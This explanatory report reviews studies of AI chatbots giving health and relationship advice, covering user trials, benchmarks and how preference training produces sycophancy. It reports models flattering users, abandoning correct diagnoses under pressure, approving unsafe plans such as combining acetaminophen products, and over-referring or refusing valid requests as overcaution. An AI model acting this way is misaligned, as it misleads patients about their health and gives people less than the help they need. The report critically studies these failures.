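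The chatbot users did worse than the control group at naming relevant conditions. The paper's abstract describes them as "no better", which is true but understates the result. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, and their odds of naming one of the most serious possibilities were 1.57 times as high. The scoring may have contributed to this, because wrong guesses weren't penalized and a group that listed more conditions would have scored higher.

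For these ten cases, the trial found no measurable benefit from a chatbot over a web search, and it did not find that chatbots led people to choose worse care. In an online summary of the trial, Bean and colleagues go further and write that "people are better off not using chatbots". The result on naming conditions supports this claim, but the result on next steps doesn't, and the next step determines whether a patient gets care in time.

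### Where the accuracy was lost

When the models received the full case, they named a relevant condition in about 95% of attempts. When participants described the case themselves, a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, an average drop of about 26 points. Participants included a relevant condition in their final answer at most 34% or 35% of the time, a further average drop of at least 34 points.

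Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg tells heise that it is "somewhat misleading" to compare users with the models alone, because experts probably wrote the questions given to the models. Doctors did write the cases, and few patients would describe themselves so clearly. But the participants had read the same text, so the comparison still shows how much of it they failed to pass on to the models.

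To see what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, and the other nine never did.

One participant told a chatbot about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, and it suggested indigestion. The case described gallstones, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. The participant had left out where the pain was and how often it came. Those details would probably have led the chatbot to the right answer, but someone who doesn't suspect gallstones has no reason to think these details matter.

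The Star's article attributes about half of the mistakes to user error. That estimate seems to come from the 16 incomplete first messages, and it puts too much of the blame on users. A doctor who heard only "severe stomach pains" would ask where it hurt. Andrew Bean, the trial's lead author, says in the same article that chatbots should ask follow-up questions too.

The models also made mistakes. Twice they began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. Twice they responded almost entirely to a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model gave a British participant part of an American phone number and Australia's emergency number.

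Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot was likely to discuss. Others handled the chatbot well. Some steered the conversation away from its mistakes, and one seems to have withheld a symptom to test its suggestions.

The larger loss came after the chatbot replied. Chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were correct. Random picks from the chatbot's suggestions would have been correct about 34% of the time, so participants were only slightly better than chance at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

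Rebecca Payne, the trial's lead doctor, writes in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that participants did not always notice or remember the right diagnosis when they answered. Others may have noticed it but preferred another answer. In explaining their choices, two participants described the chatbot as they would a person, and one wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

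### Two messages about the same brain haemorrhage

Two participants read the same case of subarachnoid haemorrhage but got opposite advice from GPT-4o. The first mentioned a "terrible headache" but didn't say how it had begun or ask a question. GPT-4o suggested a migraine, recommended rest and an over-the-counter painkiller, and advised seeing a professional only if the symptoms persisted or got worse.

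The other participant, whom GPT-4o directed to emergency care, said twice that the headache had come on suddenly and asked what to do. This time GPT-4o's reply included meningitis and brain haemorrhage as possible causes.

A severe headache that reaches full strength almost at once is the classic sign of this kind of bleeding, so the first participant had left out the most important fact. Most people wouldn't know that, and might well think the word "terrible" conveyed the danger, but a doctor would care more about how quickly the pain started.

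But the first reply was bad even without that fact. Both participants mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can also be signs of meningitis, and GPT-4o made that connection in the other conversation. In the first, it could have asked how the headache began or whether the user had a fever. Instead it offered a harmless explanation, and some common painkillers, including aspirin, can make bleeding worse.

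These two conversations can't show how much of the difference came from the wording, because chatbots sometimes give different replies to identical messages. Adam Mahdi, the senior author, tells Science News that nobody knows why the small change had such a large effect.

### Why exams and simulated patients did not predict the result

Developers often cite medical exam scores as evidence that a model is ready for patients. Bean and colleagues tested this with MedQA, a standard set of questions from medical licensing exams. They picked the 236 questions about conditions relevant to their ten cases and compared each model's score with the results of the people who had used it.

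The models mostly reached the 60% needed to pass, but their scores had little connection with how well people did when using them. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the answer right. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and a short list of possible answers. The candidate doesn't have to get the facts from a worried patient or make sure the patient understands the reply, and the trial's participants lost most of the accuracy at those two steps.

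Simulated patients, which seem like a better test because they hold a conversation, did much better than the real participants on both questions. The researchers told GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a case, and had it consult one of the three models before answering the same two questions. Across 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right next step 57.3% of the time.

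The simulated patients scored too high, and their scores were also a poor guide to which cases real people found difficult. When simulated patients using GPT-4o scored 10 points higher on one case than on another, real people scored only about 3 points higher at choosing next steps. That link was weaker for the other two models, and there was no link for naming conditions.

The simulated patients were also too alike. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, either all ten chose the right next step or none did, while real people given the same case split between answers. A language model playing a patient probably summarises the case similarly each time and is less likely to leave out an important symptom. Simulated tests are cheap and quick to repeat, but they leave out much of the human variation that caused problems for real users.

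### Objections to the trial

Companies have since replaced all three models. According to The Star, OpenAI told the New York Times that its current models are significantly better at health questions and about six times as likely as the earlier version to ask a follow-up question. More follow-up questions could reduce the first loss, because a user who doesn't think to mention how a headache started may be asked about it. But the figure comes from OpenAI's own data and doesn't show whether the chatbot asks the right question.

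Mahdi answers that the models' medical knowledge was already so good that little was left to improve. That is right about naming conditions, where the models alone scored 95%, but not about next steps, where they scored 56%.

Some evidence supports Payne's reply that newer models still have the same problems. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models ten times each on 45 cases. The most accurate, o1-mini, was right 78% of the time, and newer models were no better overall. In HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System*, Marvin Kopka, who studies triage tools in Berlin, draws a similar conclusion from a test that included GPT-5. Nearly all the models recommended a doctor for problems people could have treated at home. The two accounts may describe the same project, so they may not be independent evidence.

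But none of these tests involved users, and the Oxford trial found that a model's performance alone doesn't predict how people will do with it. This weakens Payne's reply as much as OpenAI's. A more cautious model might even help people like the trial's participants, who tended to underestimate urgency, if they followed its advice. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models would lead to better decisions, and their trial can't show that people using a current chatbot would get the same results.

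Another objection is that the participants weren't ill. Ethan Goh of Stanford points out in The Star that people may use a chatbot differently for their own health than for a made-up case. A real patient can feel where it hurts and can answer questions that a written case doesn't cover. They have a much stronger reason to concentrate than someone earning £2.25 for an online study. But they may also be frightened, in pain or confused.

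The control group also worked from invented cases for the same small payment, so low motivation should have reduced both groups' scores. It could still have reduced the chatbot users' scores more, because describing a case fully takes more effort than typing two symptoms into a search engine. The trial ended when participants submitted their answers, whereas the UK AI Security Institute's trial of personal advice followed people who could act on the advice they received.

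The trial did not include any product built to interview patients. Kerstin Denecke of the Bern University of Applied Sciences tells heise that a medical chatbot should take a structured history, as a doctor does, and should not make a diagnosis. This design would deal with both main problems, because users would not have to know what to mention or choose among several diagnoses.

### Later studies and systems that ask questions

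Few studies have tested what lay people decide with newer models, and none seems to have compared a current chatbot with people's usual sources, as the Oxford study did with older ones. The closest studies each address only part of the question.

A German experiment did measure decisions, though it too used a ChatGPT model from 2024. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each of 600 people one of 27 cases written by patients who were deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose emergency care, a doctor or self-care. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, an app that asks about symptoms in a structured way, and chose again.

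Ada's advice raised the share of correct decisions from 53.2% to 64.5%. ChatGPT's advice made no difference, with 54.8% correct before and 54.2% after.

The researchers entered the symptoms into each system themselves and showed participants the results, so participants couldn't leave out a vital fact. ChatGPT received the whole case and still didn't help, so users' incomplete descriptions can't be the only problem. Its advice may have been no more accurate than the participants' own judgment. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a review of earlier studies, found average triage accuracy of 58% to 70% for language models and 47% to 62% for lay people, which suggests that some models are little more accurate than the people who consult them.

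The team also interviewed 24 people as they used the systems. Some found the amount of information overwhelming, and some complained that replies were generic. When recommendations contradicted each other, people tended to treat the problem as more urgent and go to a doctor.

Ada's result is encouraging for systems that ask questions, but it is probably a best case. Kopka and colleagues picked Ada because it was among the most accurate apps in earlier studies, and three team members entered the symptoms separately and used the majority result. Someone at home would answer Ada's questions once, and perhaps wrongly. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions* (Cheng, 2026) summarises another favourable study of an AI symptom checker. The study looked at both the care people intended to seek and the care they actually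 sought, and found less uncertainty and more appropriate use of health services. Neither study shows that a general-purpose chatbot would do the same.

Google researchers have tested whether a language model does better when it asks the questions. In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), 13,917 people described their own symptoms to one of five versions of an AI agent in the Fitbit app. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four questioned the user before settling on a list of possible diagnoses. Two of these used the standard questions that medical students learn, and the other two chose their own questions.

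The researchers counted a list as correct if its top five diagnoses included the one the person later reported receiving from a health professional. The versions that asked questions were about 28% more accurate on average than the one led by the user. Lists were correct 78% of the time with the standard questions and 72% of the time with questions the model chose, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

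This experiment answers the objection about invented symptoms, and it suggests that much of the information missing from the Oxford conversations can be recovered. But only 1,228 participants reported a professional's diagnosis, and the researchers couldn't check whether those diagnoses were right. They also scored the AI's list rather than the user's decision. People in the Oxford trial chose badly from an average of two suggestions, so a list of five may be even harder to choose from, even when it includes the right answer.

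Another Google team studied a lower-stakes task, preparing for a doctor's appointment. Adam Rodman, the Boston physician, tells OPB that chatbots are useful just before or after an appointment, though he discourages using one for emergencies. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain chatbot with an agent that asked about the patient's situation, explained what to expect, and drew up a list of questions for the doctor. Both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The analysis covered 802 American adults, who used one or the other between November 2025 and May 2026.

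Among users who completed a survey afterwards, 73.8% of those who used the agent felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% of those who used the plain chatbot. The agent's users were also more likely to feel confident about what to ask (81.4% compared with 67.1%). Doctors who didn't know how the study worked reviewed a sample of the conversations and rated 67.2% of the agent's as comprehensive, compared with 50.6% of the plain chatbot's.

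The two programs used the same model and differed only in their instructions, so this is good evidence that a company can make a chatbot more useful without making the model more knowledgeable. Every participant used AI, so this isn't evidence that using a chatbot is better than writing a list of questions on paper.

How prepared patients felt is also a doubtful measure of how prepared they were, because their ratings of the conversations had no significant correlation with the doctors' ratings. Tan and colleagues asked people two weeks later whether they had seen a doctor and used the questions, but received answers about only 95 of the 866 conversations, 22 of them with the plain chatbot.

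## Why chatbots agree and reassure, and what that does to medical advice

The mismatch between patients' and doctors' ratings in Google's study of appointment preparation points to a wider problem. Developers use people's ratings to train chatbots, which can therefore learn to give replies that people like instead of correct ones.

### How preference training works

Preference training usually has three steps. First, a model writes two replies to the same message, and a person, or another model that imitates people's choices, picks the better one. Second, the developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which gives every reply a score. The standard formula for turning two scores into a prediction is

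P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores of replies A and B. If the scores are equal, each reply has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. The developer adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made.

In the third step, the chatbot writes new replies and the reward model scores them. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

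A small preference for agreement can grow a great deal in that last step. Suppose a man writes that his headache is surely just stress. One reply agrees with him, and another says it could be something else. If raters choose the agreeable reply 55% of the time, the formula scores it only about 0.2 higher. But that step favours whichever reply scores higher, so with no restraint the chatbot would end up agreeing every time rather than 55% of the time.

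Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the chatbot agreed half the time before training and β is 0.1, it will agree 88% of the time afterward.

A separate reward for accuracy can prevent this. If it gives the correcting reply an extra 0.3, that reply leads by 0.1 overall, and the chatbot agrees only 27% of the time. But if the developer halves the weight of that reward, the agreeable reply leads by 0.05 and agreement rises to 62%. All these numbers are invented to illustrate why a modest change to the rewards can greatly change a chatbot's behaviour.

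### Evidence that training causes it

In an early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants on four kinds of writing task and found sycophancy in all of them. Existing records of people's choices between replies also showed that people were more likely to choose a reply that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one. The team concluded that people's preferences were probably part of the cause of sycophancy.

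Later work suggests that preference training isn't the whole cause. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of openly available models, saved at different stages of training. Models that had only been pre-trained rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, but all the versions with some post-training dropped their answers. Post-training usually starts with examples of ideal replies, before anyone compares two answers, so this behavior may begin there. The team also found a second kind of sycophancy with a different origin, which may explain why earlier researchers saw sycophancy in models before post-training.

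### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing it on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions by Sunday in response to its behaviour, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

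OpenAI's explanation resembles the example of the weakened accuracy reward. The update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which OpenAI says "had been holding sycophancy in check". In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the problem worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

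OpenAI's checks before release had also failed. The update did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update anyway. Asking users whether they like a model is a poor way to detect flattery, because they may well prefer a more flattering model.

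In its first statement about the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change its training methods and instructions to discourage sycophancy. It later said it would also test for sycophancy before releases and treat behaviour problems as a reason to delay a launch. It also admitted it had not focused on how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

### Training models to sound warmer

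A chatbot can become less accurate even if nobody rewards it for agreeing. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Nature, April 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style. They told it to keep the meaning and facts the same, and checked a sample of 50. They then trained GPT-4o, two Llama models, a Mistral model and a Qwen model on the rewritten replies.

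The researchers compared each warm model with its original on questions with known answers. Error rates on medical exam questions rose by 8.6 percentage points. The average increase across all four sets of questions, which also covered trivia, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories, was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract reports larger increases of 10 to 30 points, presumably for particular models or harder conditions.

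The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. This is worrying for medical advice because people who ask about symptoms are often upset and may already have a theory about the cause.

The team tested other explanations for the extra errors. Warm models gave shorter replies, but their error rates were still about 7 points higher after allowing for length. All but the smallest did as well as before on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so they hadn't become less capable overall. The team also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These cold models had error rates ranging from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Warmth, or something that came with it, therefore probably caused the extra errors.

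Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every way of making a model warm has this effect. All five models date from 2024, and large companies may use more careful methods. When the team instructed three of the models to be warm instead of retraining them, accuracy fell less, and the drop was less consistent. They suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies, though nobody yet knows whether that would keep a model both warm and honest.

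### Requests that rest on a mistake

Models can also go along with a medical mistake that they have the knowledge to correct. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five models to write persuasive letters about 50 drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name. Each letter was supposed to say that the brand-name drug had new side effects and that people should take the generic instead. The two are the same drug, and the team had already shown that the models could match the names almost perfectly. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini wrote the letter every time, and Llama 3 8B wrote it for 47 of the 50 drugs. Llama 3 70B refused most often, but only for 21 of the 50.

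A patient could innocently make the same mistake by asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is a brand of acetaminophen. But the researchers asked for persuasive writing rather than an answer to a question, so their result may partly measure how readily the models follow instructions. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) warn in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that researchers measure sycophancy in several ways and struggle to separate it from related faults. All five models in the drug test are also old, so the result can't show what current models would do.

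### Patients who insist on the wrong diagnosis

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer models in a situation closer to a consultation. It gave nine models 1,391 cases written in the patient's voice. After each model had listed its five most likely diagnoses, a simulated patient said three times that they believed they had a particular condition. The patient never added a symptom or test result, so the medical evidence stayed the same.

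On average, the models made the patient's wrong diagnosis their first choice in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when that diagnosis was a close alternative to the right one. Some models accepted diseases the researchers had invented, such as "Avernex syndrome", and Google's Gemma 3 did so half the time.

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the two models that ordinary people are most likely to use, did much better. They were the free versions of Claude and ChatGPT at the time of the test. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the close alternative in 10.7% of conversations, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 15.7%. Claude Sonnet 5 never accepted an invented disease, while GPT-5.6 Luna accepted one 2.8% of the time.

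But a model can abandon its diagnosis without adopting the patient's. When the patient suggested a close alternative, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its first choice in 41.5% of conversations and Claude Sonnet 5 in 29.5%. When the patient expressed doubt without suggesting another disease, the nine models overall changed their first choice 65% of the time.

Some of those changes might have been improvements, since the first diagnosis was often wrong in the harder cases. But on exam-style cases, every model became less accurate under pressure. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna each lost about 12 percentage points when the patient proposed a close alternative. Not all of the instability was sycophancy, since GPT-5.6 Luna also dropped 19.5% of the diagnoses it had rated most certain when the patient asked a neutral follow-up question.

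The results are good evidence that even current models can drop a correct diagnosis without a medical reason. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens to real patients, because the simulated patients used more medical language than most real ones would, and Manoranjan and colleagues turned off the models' option to reason at length before answering.

### Why the measured rates differ so much

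Two other 2026 studies tested some of the same models and got very different results. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) asked five openly available models 500 medical questions, then contradicted their correct answers with a false claim. The models agreed with the claim 7% of the time, compared with 2.5% when it was in the opening question. After answering, they agreed 9% of the time with users who claimed to be doctors and 5% of the time with users who claimed no expertise.

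Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, wrote 600 conversations in which a user wants approval for something unsafe, such as staying at home with a serious symptom. The user first asks, then cites personal experience, friends and outside sources, and finally demands agreement. Across 20 models, 5.9% of replies to the opening message gave unsafe agreement, rising to 58.5% after the first push and 75.7% at the final demand.

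| Model | Gave in after one challenge (Ping and colleagues) | Unsafe agreement over five messages (Joy and Farhan) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.4% | 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.5% | 65.4% |

The kind of pressure probably explains much of the difference, because a single challenge to a fact is easier to resist than repeated demands for permission. The scoring matters too, because Joy and Farhan counted a reply as unsafe if it supported the user's plan, even if it also contained sensible warnings. Ping and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B to judge every reply, including its own. This may have raised its score slightly, although its judgments agreed closely with human ones.

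One of the 600 conversations shows how a persistent user can get a dangerous answer. The user wanted approval for taking more than one product containing acetaminophen, which can damage the liver in overdose. GPT-OSS-120B gave safe advice three times, then agreed after the user cited outside sources, even though the researchers had instructed it not to be sycophantic.

Not all newer commercial models did better in this test. GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest rate of unsafe agreement, 21.9%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's was 66.1%. The models did worst on questions about whether to seek care, where agreement is most likely to keep someone with an emergency at home.

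### When relatives play symptoms down

People often mention what their family thinks. In the borderline cases of the Mount Sinai test, reassuring comments from friends or relatives made ChatGPT Health more likely to change its advice. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that most changes were towards less urgent care, but this was true of only 21 of the 40 changes they counted, with and without such a comment.

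Nearly all the changes that followed a comment also stayed within the range the doctors considered acceptable, and the comments had no significant effect in cases with a single right answer. The study shows that a relative's comment can alter the advice, but it is weak evidence that such comments make the advice dangerously reassuring. The MedPRESS conversations suggest that a user's own insistence may have a stronger effect, though no study has compared the two directly.

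### Reassurance that isn't sycophancy

A chatbot can give a wrongly reassuring answer for reasons other than pleasing the user. Training GPT-4o to disagree more would not have supplied the missing detail of how suddenly the Oxford volunteer's headache began. ChatGPT Health's advice to wait in the asthma case looks like an error of judgement, since it gave that advice even when nobody played down the symptoms.

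Researchers can tell these causes apart by keeping the medical facts the same and changing only what the user seems to want. If the advice changes more often than it does when a neutral question is repeated, sycophancy is a likely cause. If the advice is wrong whatever the user seems to want, the model needs more information or better judgement.

Sycophancy can also frighten people, because a chatbot may agree with someone who is convinced that a headache means a brain tumour. In the test of insistent patients, models were most likely to accept a wrong diagnosis when the patient claimed to have a rare disease that doctors had dismissed. They accepted it in 43% of those conversations.

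A chatbot may both alarm and reassure people with obsessive fears in the same reply. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, a conceptual paper, gives the example of someone who fears catching HIV from a door handle. A chatbot may list unlikely ways this could happen and then reassure them. A clinician would try to show the patient that the fear doesn't come true, whereas the chatbot's reply treats the fear as reasonable. The argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure the effect.

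### Too much reassurance or too much alarm

The simplest way to avoid false reassurance is to send more people to a doctor, but chatbots already do this too often in minor cases. In the German experiment by Kopka and colleagues, people's overall accuracy did not change after they saw ChatGPT's advice, but the share of home-treatable problems they correctly recognised fell from 16.3% to 8.1%. Their recognition of emergencies rose from 68.2% to 90.9%, but the study included too few emergencies to rule out chance.

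Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT Health made both kinds of error because it tends to choose the middle of the scale. Isaac Kohane says in Mount Sinai's announcement that chatbots are least safe "where judgment separates missed emergencies from needless alarm".

Suppose 1,000 people ask about a headache and 10 of them have an emergency. One chatbot sends 9 of those 10 to hospital, along with 200 people who don't need to go. A more cautious version sends all 10, along with 500 who don't need to go. The extra caution catches one more emergency and causes 300 more needless trips. If missing an emergency is a thousand times as bad as a needless trip, the cautious version is better. But it may lose that advantage if people who went to hospital for nothing stop following its advice.

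Sycophancy makes a chatbot miss more emergencies and also send more healthy people to hospital. If calm people can talk it out of recommending hospital and frightened people can talk it into doing so, its advice depends partly on their temperament instead of their symptoms. Reducing sycophancy could therefore reduce both errors, while making the chatbot more cautious reduces missed emergencies but sends more healthy people to hospital.

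### Remedies and their costs

Researchers have measured several remedies, mostly on older or openly available models. The table gives the results for four of them.

| Remedy | Models | Benefit | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model it may refuse, and to recall the drug names first (Chen and colleagues) | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Refused 94% of the false requests and explained why | None in this test |
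| Train on 300 false requests with good refusals (Chen and colleagues) | GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B | Refusals of false requests about cancer drugs rose from 12% to 100% and from 30% to 99% | Met only 15 and 12 of 20 valid requests |
| Instruct the model not to be sycophantic (Joy and Farhan) | 20 models | Unsafe agreement fell from 58.0% to 43.9% | Ambiguous replies rose from 16.6% to 21.5% |
| Train the model on medicine (Manoranjan and colleagues) | MedGemma, compared with Gemma 3 | Acceptance of invented diseases fell from 50.0% to 26.2% | More ambiguous replies in Joy and Farhan's test (20.1%, compared with 14.1%) |

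The first remedy worked well partly because the researchers knew which fact the model needed to recall. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a company can't write a reminder for every mistake users might make.

Training on false requests is more general, since the improvement carried over to subjects that weren't in the training examples. Chen and colleagues say the trained models did not refuse too much, because they met most valid requests and explained their refusals. But refusing 5 or 8 of 20 valid requests is a considerable drawback. Ten of the 20 concerned real drug safety recalls, which patients need to know about. The test was small, though, and a developer could probably reduce the refusals by adding valid requests to the training examples.

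The instruction against sycophancy is easy to add, but about a third of the improvement came from replies that became ambiguous instead of safe. An ambiguous reply is better than approval of a dangerous plan, but it may still leave someone at home who should have gone to hospital.

Giving a model the correct answer doesn't fully protect it from pressure. When Ping and colleagues put the verified answer in the model's instructions, the rate of giving in after a challenge fell only from 7.8% to 6.3%. The rate fell more, from 3.7% to 1.3%, when the false claim was in the opening question. In the MedPRESS test, letting models reason at length before replying had mixed results. GPT-OSS-20B gave in 1.8 messages later on average, while Phi-4-Mini gave in slightly sooner.

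Warning users about sycophancy may not help much. Manoranjan and colleagues cite a study in which warnings changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them. If that result holds for medical advice, a warning label would be a poor substitute for making the model less sycophantic.

A developer could also overdo these remedies. The user is always wrong in the MedPRESS conversations, so a model that gave a safe first answer and never changed it would score perfectly. But real patients are sometimes right to object. A woman who tells a chatbot that her pain is nothing like her usual indigestion may be correcting its mistake, and a model trained to resist all pressure might stick to its original answer.

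## What the evidence shows about relationship advice

Researchers can't grade relationship advice as right or wrong, so they have mostly measured how often chatbots take the user's side and what people say they will do after getting the advice. A few have followed up weeks later to ask how people felt.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

The best-known study is from Stanford and appeared in Science in March 2026. Cheng and colleagues gave three sets of text to 11 models, four from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and seven openly available ones from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. The first set contained 3,027 open-ended requests for advice. The second contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The team chose only posts where readers had decided the writer was in the wrong. The third contained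 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as lying about having sent documents.

The team used another AI model to record whether each reply endorsed or opposed what the user had done or planned to do. They then calculated the percentage of endorsements among replies that took a clear side. For the advice requests, they compared this with human answers from top-voted Reddit comments and professional advice columnists. The human answers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time.

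The models' rate was 48% higher than that. They sided with the writer in 51% of the disputes the writer had lost and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. The headline figure of 49% matches the average of these three numbers.

The reported increases, including the 48%, are probably in percentage points. They can't all be relative increases, because the human rate for the forum disputes was 0% (the team had chosen them that way), and a relative increase over zero is impossible. If the 48% is in percentage points, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the advice requests on which they took a side, compared with 39% for humans. A relative increase of 48% would put the models' rate at about 58%.

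The typical model clearly endorsed or opposed what the user was doing in only 885 of its 3,027 replies to advice requests, or about 29%. These judgments usually favoured the user. Cheng and colleagues argue in the 2025 preprint of their paper that a reply can also approve implicitly, by offering suggestions without questioning the user's story.

Reddit votes are a doubtful standard for who is right. The voters are strangers who have heard only one side, and the researchers acknowledge that these voters may share the biases of a particular population. The result held up when the researchers used the judgments of paid online workers instead. Hearing only one side also can't explain why the models approved of the writers, because the voters read the same accounts and judged the writers to be wrong.

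### What agreement does to the person who asked

The Stanford team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes adapted from the forum, and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum's voters that they were in the wrong. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot took their side about as often as commercial models do, while the other challenged them.

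The table shows how the people who got agreement differed from those who got criticism, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
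| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own lives. Based on the percentages, average willingness to make amends in the live chats was about 4.9 when the chatbot criticized people and 4.4 when it agreed with them. On average, people were still more willing than unwilling to make amends after talking to the agreeable chatbot.

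Participants also wrote letters to the other person. After critical replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after agreeable ones. The team treats this result as exploratory, but writing an apology is closer to real behaviour than rating how likely one is to apologise.

Neither a friendly tone nor a label saying whether a person or an AI wrote the reply made a difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. People trusted advice more when they thought a person had written it, but agreement influenced them just as much when they thought it came from AI. This suggests that a friend who always takes your side would do similar damage, and that telling users they are talking to a machine won't protect them. Agreement also raised trust in the adviser by 6% to 9%, and some participants described the agreeable chatbot as "objective" or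 "fair".

The experiments lacked a group that got no advice, which is an important gap. Everyone received either agreement or disapproval. The agreeable replies may have made people stubborn, or the critical ones may have made them contrite, and the experiments can't show how much each contributed. The team did try neutral replies, but people often read them as approval.

It is also unclear whether more willingness to repair the relationship was always better. In the imagined disputes, most people would say that the participant owed an apology. But in the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, and some participants may have been right to feel wronged. The study is good evidence that an AI's agreement changes how people see a quarrel. But the team asked for fairly minor conflicts, to avoid distressing anyone, and measured people's intentions straight after the chat, so the study can't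 show whether anyone went on to apologise or whether the effect lasts long enough to matter in a marriage.

Some articles still quote the preprint, which reported 50% instead of 49% and two experiments with 1,604 people instead of three with 2,405. The published paper added the experiment that varied the label. The other two experiments gave the same results in both versions.

### What Anthropic found in real conversations

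In an April 2026 study of personal guidance, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade its own users' conversations with Claude on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave only deserved praise and spoke frankly. Sonnet 4.5 marked 9% of all guidance conversations as sycophantic, but 25% of those about relationships. Only spirituality had a higher rate, at 38%. In some relationship conversations, Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong. In others, at users' request, it helped them interpret ordinary friendliness as romantic interest.

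The 25% figure covers all kinds of relationship questions, while Stanford's 51% comes from disputes chosen because the writer was at fault, so the two can't be compared.

Anthropic says relationship conversations are more often sycophantic partly because users push back more in them. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations and 15% of others. Across all subjects, conversations were sycophantic 18% of the time when the user pushed back and 9% of the time otherwise. If pushback raises the rate by nine points, six more conversations with pushback in every hundred would raise it by about half a point, but the gap is 16 points. Unless pushback has a much larger effect in relationship conversations than elsewhere, most of the gap must have another cause. The most likely cause is that users give one-sided accounts, which Anthropic also mentions.

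To train its next models, Anthropic wrote artificial relationship conversations that used the tactics of real users, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or flooding it with one-sided detail. Claude produced two replies to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's published principles. To test the result, the researchers had the new model continue real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, as if the earlier replies were its own. In this test, Claude Opus 4.7's rate of sycophancy about relationships was half that of Opus 4.6.

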